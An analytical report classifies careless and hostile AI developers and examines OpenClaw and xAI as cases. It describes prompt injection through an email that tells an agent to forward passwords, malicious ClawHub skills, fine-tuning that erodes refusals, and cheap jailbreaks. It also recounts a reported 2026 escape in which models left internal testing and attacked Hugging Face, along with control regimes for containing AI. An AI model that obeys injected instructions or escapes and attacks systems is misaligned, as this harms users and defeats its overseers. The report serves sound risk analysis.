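# Kinds of careless and hostile AI developers, and which carry the most catastrophic risk

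## Five kinds of careless or hostile AI developer

The people and organisations that build, modify or use artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much care they take. Some test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and watch for abuse afterwards, while others do neither. The careless tail consists of those who take the least care, whether from inability, neglect, conviction or hostile aims. This group matters out of proportion to its size if one badly handled system could cause a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves that word for widespread harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order.

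A weakest-link risk is one whose size depends on the least careful actor, not the average one. If nineteen households in a block of flats lock the shared street door and the twentieth props it open, a burglar can walk in despite the others' care. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), a paper on the economics of public goods, describes the weakest-link rule, under which everyone's protection equals the smallest amount anyone provides, and the opposite best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. Safety research comes close to the best-shot rule, since one laboratory's published method can serve every other laboratory, but whether the others apply the method is a weakest-link matter.

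Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) apply similar reasoning to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They imagine a research team that publishes a model with biological capabilities because it would speed up research and perhaps save lives. Every other group may judge the danger of a biological weapon too great, but their restraint makes no difference once the least risk-averse group has released the model. This reasoning applies only to actors able to do the damage, since a student who trains a tiny model without precautions endangers hardly anyone. The number of capable actors also matters because each one adds its own chance of failure.

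### What would change their behaviour

Careless and hostile developers have little in common beyond the danger they create, and a remedy that works on one kind can be useless against another. This section therefore sorts them by what would change their behavior.

| Kind | Description | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Under-resourced actor | Would take more care if it had the money, staff or knowledge | Help, such as free tools, funding or advice |
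| Negligent actor | Has the means to take care and does not use them | Penalties, or customers who take their business elsewhere |
| Opposed actor | Rejects safety measures on principle, as needless, harmful or a form of censorship | Argument, or legal compulsion where argument fails |
| Criminal actor | Builds, modifies or uses AI for illegal gain or harm | Denial of access to models, accounts and computing power |
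| State programme | A government body, or a group working for one, whose aims can conflict with other countries' safety | Bargains with other states, or deterrence |

Outsiders can seldom run these tests in advance. An under-resourced developer and a negligent one may both release an untested model, and outsiders can tell them apart only when someone offers free help and the under-resourced one accepts it. The negligent developer behaves like the firm in economics textbooks, which follows a rule once the likely penalty exceeds the cost of compliance. Penalties can also force an opposed developer to comply, so the two may look alike to a regulator. But an opposed developer who sincerely thinks a danger is imaginary might change course after a convincing demonstration, whereas a negligent one may accept the demonstration and still do nothing.

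Safety advice is useless against criminals who want the harm or the profit from it, and the law already threatens to punish them, so the remaining option is to keep the means of causing harm out of their reach. The same is true of mass-harm groups, which are non-state groups that want large numbers of people to die. Denying a government those means is harder, because it has its own money, laboratories and intelligence services, and no court has reliable authority over it. Other governments can still offer to limit their own activities if it does the same, or threaten to retaliate.

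The kinds describe conduct at a given time, and an organisation can move between them. A start-up goes from under-resourced to negligent if it raises a billion dollars and still hires no safety staff. A company can also fit several kinds at once, for instance if it lacks experts on biological weapons and opposes regulation out of conviction.

BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, suggests ways to reduce the risk when many actors are able and motivated to deploy dangerous AI. These include nonproliferation, which reduces the number of actors with the ability; deterrence, which penalises dangerous deployment; and assurance, which lets actors make credible promises to one another. They correspond roughly to the denial, penalties and bargains in the table.

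### Builders, modifiers and users

The word "developer" covers people who do different things with a model. A builder trains one, which takes enormous computing power and a large staff at the leading edge. A modifier changes a model that somebody else has released, usually an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A user only runs or queries a model.

The distinction matters because a modifier can remove a builder's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. After a conversation with an AI researcher, Karnofsky (2022) notes in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* that it could be relatively easy to train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but that it also seemed relatively easy for others to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further.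 Filters and monitoring that run on the builder's own servers offer no protection once someone else has a copy of the model's parameters.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how little work it can take to make a benign AI system dangerous. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and unfamiliar molecules that might be deadlier. These candidates were still far from being weapons, since someone would have to make the substance and spread it. But the hard work of building the model had already been done for a benign purpose.

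Any of the five kinds can fill any of the three roles. A criminal who could never train a large model can query one for a monthly fee, and a state programme may build, modify and use models. Remedies have to fit the role as well as the motive. A fine on builders, for example, does nothing to an anonymous modifier, though a builder that withholds its model's parameters leaves that modifier with less to work on. Distributors, such as websites that host model files, pass models from builders to modifiers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers separately how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

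### Misuse and loss of control

AI could contribute to a catastrophe through misuse, in which people use it to do harm, or through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intent. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional harm by humans with the help of a capable model, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. To address intentional harm, Chin lists checking customers' identities, detecting malicious use and strengthening security around models. The remedies listed for unintended harm are clearer accountability and studying the causes of past failures.

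An incident in 2026 was a small-scale example of lost control. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but the attack began inside a company that outside reviewers rate as more careful than most. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) connects the attack with researchers' fears that the industry is racing to build powerful systems while safety measures lag.

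Misuse requires someone who intends harm, although a careless developer may supply the tool. Loss of control can happen without any ill will, starting with a developer that is understaffed, ignores warnings, thinks the warnings are foolish, or is fairly careful but in a hurry. An actor can therefore be dangerous by one route and harmless by the other. A petty fraudster who uses a commercial chatbot is unlikely to create a runaway system, but a well-meaning laboratory with poor containment plausibly could.

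### Earlier divisions

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks are accidental, like the disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Rogue AIs are an internal cause, because agents far more intelligent than people are difficult to control. One company can fall under several of these headings. The scheme does not distinguish a laboratory that cannot pay for a safety team from one that chooses not to, and it has no heading for people who reject safety measures out of conviction. It does include competition, which can make a careful company behave like a negligent one. A division by actor can miss this because competition is not a type of developer.

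Chin's survey of earlier work includes a scheme based on accountability that comes closer to the five kinds. Three of its six types are wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation, which correspond to negligent, criminal and state actors. The other three are diffusion of responsibility, effects that are bigger than expected and effects that are worse than expected. These describe how harm arises, regardless of a developer's poverty or principles.

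A different approach starts from the attitude of the company. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, an essay by a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes four regimes under which someone might try to keep an AI system in check:

- In the "safety case" regime, a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the precautions.
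- A rushed reasonable developer cares about the danger but is in too great a hurry to err on the side of caution.
- A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an existential war, a country is indifferent between defeat by its enemy and a takeover by AI.

Shlegeris focuses on the unreasonable company, and imagines ten employees there who worry about catastrophe and have perhaps 3% of its computing power. They could use only measures that need few resources and don't disrupt anyone else's work. Commenters on the essay doubted that they could do even that much. One argued that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work, and that the employees' likely share of computing power was closer to 0.3%. The dispute is especially relevant to negligent actors because it concerns how much a few careful people can achieve when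 management won't devote resources to safety.

The essay also distinguishes a world with one irresponsible leader from a world with several equals, some of them irresponsible. Under an irresponsible leader, careful companies that lag behind might do best by producing safety research that the leader can adopt. Among equals, Shlegeris thinks it very likely that at least some companies will be this careless, and would have their worried employees concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own companies. But the essay's definition of an unreasonable developer groups incompetence, which calls for training and tools, with unwillingness, which calls for pressure. The scheme covers loss of control at companies that build powerful models. It excludes criminals and people who modify models, and includes states only as parties to a war.

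Karnofsky draws a simpler contrast between cautious and "incautious" actors. Cautious actors are more likely to make major efforts against misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. In his scenario, a company called Magma is about to build an AI system powerful enough to transform the world, and an international agency watches for dangerous projects. Both should share information selectively. Advice on the sources of misalignment and security holes could lead even incautious actors to change how they train their models, but if those actors got the parameters of a powerful, unsafe model, they could deploy it with little further effort. If such measures failed, governments might have to suppress dangerous projects, as a last resort through cyberattacks or the threat of force.

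That plan does not specify how to decide which developers are cautious, or explain why the others are not. The reasons matter because a developer who lacks knowledge would welcome advice that an opposed one might not read. Karnofsky mentions actors who would use even a well-aligned system dangerously, but he discusses misuse only briefly, as a relatively unexplored subject.

### The AI Safety Index

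Sorting developers this way requires some evidence of how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest regular comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, published in July 2026, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and responding to what it finds. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

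Staff at the institute gathered public documents, test results and news reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains closest to their field. They judged companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades into an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

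| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C* | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
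| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

*The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, the accompanying text a C+.

The three failing companies are xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The leading companies also score poorly on existential safety, the domain closest to loss of control. The best grade there is a D+, and the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Careless companies can thus raise the risk indirectly, by giving careful ones a reason to weaken their commitments.

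The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to talk, but the Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it cannot examine how well companies guard their model parameters against theft, because they rarely publish such details. An F may therefore reflect either a lack of safety work or a failure to disclose it.

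The grades also depend heavily on judgement. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed, and the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer that disagrees with that policy scores lower on this indicator regardless of how it runs its laboratory. The reviewers graded OpenAI before its models attacked Hugging Face, so its grade does not reflect the attack.

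Direct tests of models avoid some of these problems. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Two kept their safeguards, but testers broke those of xAI's model and third-placed Google's for under $300 each. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including those that use common tricks, and still answer harmless ones. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. These tests show how a model behaves but not why its developer left it that way, so they can't distinguish a negligent developer from an under-resourced one.

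All these comparisons start from well-known models. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly from a public ranking of the most capable models in April 2026, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition after it fell out of the top ten. Such a sample leaves out small open-source projects, criminal sellers, military laboratories and modifiers, though one of the 37 indicators covers whether companies prevent customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning.

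## OpenClaw: a small project without the means

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as sending an email or editing a file. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, started OpenClaw alone in November 2025, and it had serious security weaknesses when it spread around the world early the next year. Companies and volunteers then helped the project, which makes it a useful test of the claim that under-resourced actors take more care when they get help.

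OpenClaw passes each user's requests to models that other organisations built, so Steinberger was neither a builder nor a modifier of models. But his software let a very large number of ordinary users give those models control of their computers.

### How fast it spread

Willison (2026) dates the project's first commit, or saved code change, to November 25, 2025. About two months later, Steinberger announced its final name in OpenClaw's *Introducing OpenClaw*. He had dropped an earlier name, Clawd, after lawyers for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, objected. By the time of the announcement, the project had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. Steinberger wrote that it had grown "far beyond what I could maintain alone".

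Willison counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors by February 15. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports about 388,000 stars by August 26, 2026, and calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Starring a project is closer to bookmarking it than installing it, so these figures measure interest better than use. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* estimates use at 4.5 million new agents a week but doesn't explain how the project counts them.

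### Access and weaknesses

According to OpenClaw's security page, the agent can run commands on the computer, read and write files, fetch web pages, schedule tasks, use connected services and send messages in its owner's name. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an outside analysis of the code as it stood in February, also describes the agent as having broad control over the host machine.

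In his talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger named the combination that makes any such agent risky: it can see private data, it reads material from strangers, and it can send information out. Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the owner's saved passwords. If the agent treats this as a request from its owner, it has the access it needs to comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and no developer has a complete defence against it.

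OpenClaw also had many flaws of its own. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers 470 security advisories (notices describing a flaw) and traces them to recurring design mistakes. Some concerned how the software established who was giving an order, and others how it decided which commands to allow. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* 2026) studied 162 security-related Reddit posts and 180 problem reports on GitHub. They too found repeated failures where the software had to decide whom or what to trust.

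Anyone could publish an OpenClaw add-on, called a "skill", on a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a package of instructions and code for a new task. When Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* appeared, the marketplace held around 6,000 skills and had no filtering or moderation. TechInformed reports that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, detected hundreds of malicious skills within days. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283 of them, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed passwords or similar credentials.

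Many owners had also left their agents reachable from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, 2026. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 and considered 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. A later news story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gives SecurityScorecard's updated count. The companies used different search methods, so the rise reflects both growth and better searching. An exposed installation has not necessarily been entered by an attacker.

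Researchers disagree about whose fault the exposure was. Techzine reports that, according to SecurityScorecard, OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet unless its owner changed the settings. Censys said that the program by default accepted connections only from its own machine, and noted that the instructions recommended a protected connection for remote use. The two may have examined different versions or installation methods. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that, in a sample of about 2,500 vulnerable installations, 98.6% ran on commercial hosting services. This suggests that people had put them on servers deliberately, which gives some support for blaming owners.

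### What help changed

The project fixed some security flaws before most of the help arrived. The release that introduced the new name contained 34 security changes, and Techzine notes that a version dated January 29 fixed the critical flaws known at the time. Most of the exposed installations were still running older versions. A company that runs its own servers can update them all at once, but Steinberger had to rely on each owner to install the fix.

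The project got outside help in February. VirusTotal began scanning every skill on ClawHub, blocking those it judged malicious and rescanning the rest daily. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who had earlier demonstrated problems with the software, according to the blogger jcmunera, became the project's lead security adviser. AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for software flaws, found and helped fix 15 in about two weeks. Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running the code while very few were checking it. AISLE sells this kind of work, so it had a reason to publicize how few people were checking the code, but the fixes were still useful.

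The project was especially short of people to read security reports. It received 1,309 advisories between January 10 and April 30, about 12 a day, according to OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. Maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 that reporters had labelled critical. These are the project's own judgments about its own flaws, but even a worthless report takes time to read, and many came from automated tools. NVIDIA, the chip company, lent engineers to review reports and strengthen the code, and the Chinese technology company Tencent supplied full-time maintainers.

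OpenClaw then became a nonprofit foundation, with OpenAI and the University of Michigan among its major donors. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February. The foundation's announcement names ten initial full-time staff, six of them engineers. Steinberger had previously issued every release alone, but now a second person took part, each release needed a sign-off, and automated tests ran on every proposed change. According to OpenClaw's security roadmap, the team also wrote 148 rules to check new code for mistakes similar to past ones.

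In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed a broad audit of OpenClaw under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), it confirmed 24 flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The project had fixed all those it could act on. By its own count, OpenClaw had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. The trend is encouraging, although an audit and public reports measure different things.

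Other weaknesses remained after the project received help. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported in June that malicious skills were still turning up, including two that stole information from Apple computers. The project had warned from the start that scanning would miss some, because a skill can mislead an agent in plain language without containing any recognisable malware. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites tests of six agents in the OpenClaw family, all of which had significant vulnerabilities.

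Another obstacle was that safeguards inconvenienced users. The agent can ask permission before it runs a risky command, but the security roadmap concedes that requests come faster than people can read them, so users switch them off. Tighter limits on which files the agent could touch brought complaints, according to GitHub. Version 2.0, released in August, included a new sandbox, an isolated space where untrusted code can do less damage. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that the sandbox was off by default and that the program stored passwords and other secrets unencrypted.

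Extra staff therefore helped most with problems that more labour could solve, such as finding bugs, sorting reports and testing releases. They could not solve prompt injection, which is a research problem, and they did not settle how much inconvenience users should have to accept. The effect of the help is also hard to isolate, because it arrived alongside bad publicity and corporate customers who wanted a safer product, either of which might have produced some of the same improvements. Still, Steinberger accepted the help quickly and used it, and a developer indifferent to safety would have had less reason to do so.

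### The case for negligence

A critic can reply that a developer who can't afford an audit can still be cautious by waiting, releasing the program to a few testers, or leaving out its most dangerous abilities. Steinberger also had experience, having spent 13 years building a software company. When he announced his move to OpenAI on his personal blog, steipete, he called OpenClaw a "playground project" and wrote that an agent fit for his mother would need much more thought about safety. The release with the 34 security changes also added connections to two more chat services, so the project was still expanding the software while repairing it. The project also chose to open a marketplace for code without any moderation, and even a small team could have decided not to.

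In Steinberger's defence, he published a hobby project and had little reason to expect an audience of millions. Once people had copies, he could not recall them. Cruz notes that Steinberger himself said the software wasn't safe for everyone. He also says the team gave up some features to protect against attacks that most users would never face.

Steinberger also disputes some of the evidence against him. In a February study, *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and produced serious failures. He objects that they had disabled protections and given the agents unusually wide powers, whereas he designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent. This is a fair point about how to read the study but a weaker defence of the product, because his own team found that ordinary users also switch protections off.

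The disagreement is about whether "means" includes the ability to delay a release. If it does, almost nobody who releases unsafe software is merely under-resourced, and the category is of little use. If "means" refers to money, staff and knowledge, as it does here, Steinberger lacked the staff in January 2026, and his conduct after help arrived fits the under-resourced description well. By August that defence was weaker, because the foundation had paid engineers and some of the world's largest technology companies as partners. Leaving the sandbox off by default then looks more like a decision to favour convenience than a lack of means.

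### Losing safeguards by accident

Small teams that adapt other people's models can also weaken the models' refusals without noticing. Many fine-tune an open-weight model on examples from their own field, which can have this effect even when every example is harmless.

Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and made harmful requests before and after. The share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Plausibly, the earlier safety training fades because the examples reward the model for following every instruction and include none that it should refuse. A two-person company that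 trains a model to answer questions about appointments might check that its answers are polite and never discover that it has become more willing to help with a crime.

Those models are now old, and later work suggests that the damage is largely avoidable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on three harmless datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and ORCA. They varied basic training settings, including how far each step changes the model and how many examples it uses. Better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. They also kept a running average of the models' parameters during training to hold them closer to the originals. This preserved safety better than existing methods that require extra safety examples.

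The test for refusals was crude. It relied on stock phrases, so it could misjudge an answer that declined in unusual words. The experiments also covered only one developer's models, and 5% is still too high for a model that could help with a serious attack. But changing a setting takes almost no resources, so for this problem a small modifier mainly lacks knowledge. Free advice or safer default settings in popular training software could make up for that, though neither would stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

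### How much harm a small team can do

OpenClaw shows that one person can put powerful software on tens of thousands of publicly reachable machines in under ten weeks. A single flaw in such software can open many of those machines to the same attacker, and criminals have already tried to exploit this. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches. The reported damage is mainly stolen information and compromised computers, which is serious for the victims but nowhere near a catastrophe.

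A small team can't train a leading model, so its capacity for harm depends largely on what larger developers make available. An OpenClaw agent is only as capable as the model its owner connects to it. If the owner switches to a stronger model, the same permissions and flaws become more dangerous, even if OpenClaw's code hasn't changed. Likewise, accidental damage from fine-tuning matters much more in a model that can provide useful information about biological weapons.

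## xAI: a well-funded company accused of neglect

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build the Grok models, which answer questions in their own app and on X, formerly Twitter. xAI merged with X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026 and went public in June. The AI division has since been called SpaceXAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence. It is a builder and had far more money than the OpenClaw project.

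Zou estimates in *xAI* that training a competitive language model takes hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which xAI could afford. Tunguz's *SpaceX S-1 Analysis* reports that SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 while building the Colossus data centres and training Grok. Paying a hundred safety researchers a million dollars each would have cost less than 2% of that loss. A shortage of money therefore can't explain xAI's safety record, though good researchers can be hard to hire at any price.

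### Grok in July 2025

In early July 2025, Grok 3 posted antisemitic statements on X and praised Adolf Hitler. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports xAI's explanation that a code update had made the model rely too heavily on extremist posts by X users. xAI deleted Grok's posts and apologised. It had blamed some earlier incidents on rogue employees who got around its code reviews. If both explanations are true, a change to the live chatbot could reach the public before anyone at xAI noticed its effects.

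xAI released Grok 4 the following week without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. Such reports were voluntary, but other leading laboratories usually published them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, filled the gap more than a month late. It identifies biology as the area of highest concern, because Grok 4 scored well above human experts. xAI did not test the model's knowledge of nuclear or radiological weapons, reasoning that existing controls on those materials were strong.

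A missing report is weaker evidence of neglect than a missing safeguard, since a report doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model, but the delay still mattered. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that a developer can show a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards hold. xAI could no longer rely on the first argument for Grok 4, so its case depended on safeguards, and the public had no account of them for over a month.

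### The first frameworks

By November, xAI was testing its models under its Risk Management Framework. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sorts the tests into three groups: how easily users can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving people, and whether it has abilities that could serve both research and attacks. At the end of the year, xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with a new California law.

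That document sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

The biology condition addresses a real danger, although its value depends on how well a private set of questions represents what an attacker would ask. The MASK condition is very lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. It is also only loosely related to loss of control, because a model with a perfect honesty score might still be able to break out of a test environment or resist being shut down. xAI conceded that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises one. The company also allowed for releasing a model when the benefits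 outweigh a risk found in testing, such as giving a model with strong hacking skills to trusted defenders.

xAI listed Grok's presence on X as a safety measure too, because employees could watch public conversations and respond quickly to problems. It last updated the framework on December 30, 2025, while Grok was producing sexual images of real people on X in enormous numbers.

### The sexualised images

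xAI had opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users that month, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. People used them to make realistic fake images of others undressed. O'Shei (2026), in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, relays an estimate from Virginia's lawsuit of three million sexualised images over ten days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. That is roughly 200 images a minute, far too many for employees to catch by watching X. A filter that checked each image before posting it would have had a better chance.

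The company eventually said it had changed Grok to block such images. On January 22, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks, failing content moderation, and safety failures.

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, and New Mexico followed on December 1. Virginia's attorney general alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product", and calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to making such images, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The company blames "bad actors" for misusing the tool and says it promptly tightened protections.

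These are allegations, and New Mexico's announcement does not give dates for the warnings. If employees raised the problem before December 2025, xAI released the tool knowing what might happen, which would be a clear case of neglect. If they raised it only after the release, the warnings would instead show that xAI was slow to respond.

### Departures and a dismissal

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that six of the twelve founders had left by then, along with at least six other researchers within a few weeks. Musk attributed some departures to a reorganisation meant to speed up the company's work.

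Former employees gave other reasons for the departures. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays their comments to The Verge, a technology news site. One said many people had become disillusioned with the focus on sexual content and the lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That was not literally true, because xAI had filters for biological and chemical weapons questions. The speakers were anonymous, and some founders had left for unrelated reasons such as health or a new business. But both former employees described the same problem, and xAI had just lost the person in charge of safety.

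Devin Kim, a former engineer, made a similar complaint under his own name. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes the lawsuit he filed in California in June. Kim says he repeatedly told supervisors the company was not prioritizing safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders. He worried in particular that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026).

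This is one side of an employment dispute, and neither company had commented when the site published its report. But xAI had itself named biology as its greatest concern a month before Kim left, so his worry about weapons was not unusual. If his account is accurate, the company dismissed someone who was willing to work on the problem, and a lack of resources would not easily explain the alleged neglect.

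### What the reviewers found missing

The July 2026 AI Safety Index gave xAI an F and ranked it seventh, down from fourth. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found no tests of whether Grok can do AI research. A model with that ability could help build its successors and make progress too fast for people to check the results. The reviewers also criticized xAI for having no procedure that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release.

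This last criticism is slightly too harsh, because xAI had, on paper, made its two numbers criteria for deployment. But it did not say what would happen if a model failed, and the allowance for benefits gave managers a way around the numbers.

On June 30, after the reviewers' cutoff for evidence, xAI issued a new version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), modelled on a European Union code of practice. It covers weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and requires a finding of "acceptable" risk before public release. That partly answers the third complaint. However, it drops both numerical limits and does not name the person who decides what is acceptable. It mentions "risk owners" responsible for particular risks, but they need not have the power to stop a launch.

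SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) states that the model's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and chemistry falls below the framework's safety thresholds, but it gives no figures for those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, and an outsider can't tell what score would have delayed its release.

The same card now includes tests of AI research. In one, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to speed up the software that runs it. It tried 297 changes and submitted seven. Three of those now run in the live service, making it between 1.5% and 3.1% faster. The gains are small, but xAI presents the work as progress towards models that help train better models. It treats this ability as a selling point and doesn't say what level of it would require extra safeguards. In the "behaviors" section, which comes closest to covering loss of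 control, xAI measures only honesty and the tendency to agree with mistaken users.

### Better refusals in biology and hacking

xAI made clearer progress on misuse. LatchBio, a company that tests AI on biological work, gave leading models 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research, with the danger hidden in data or mislabelled files. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of them and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. It was the only model to pass 50% on both. This is the best evidence of improvement because an outside company designed the tasks, although Grok still failed to refuse about two in five of the hazardous ones.

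LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* traces nearly all these refusals to the model's own reasoning about a task's purpose. Other models relied mostly on separate systems that block requests. Reasoning about purpose can catch dangers that a keyword filter would miss. But the two methods work best together, since a filter may still block an attacker who persuades the model to help.

A model that is good at spotting disguised requests may still fail against a determined attack. FAR.AI's testers, as described earlier, broke an xAI model's safeguards cheaply. xAI's own results for Grok 4.6 are mixed. The model gave forbidden help in 0.04% of a set of standard attacks, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but on another test, StrongREJECT, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

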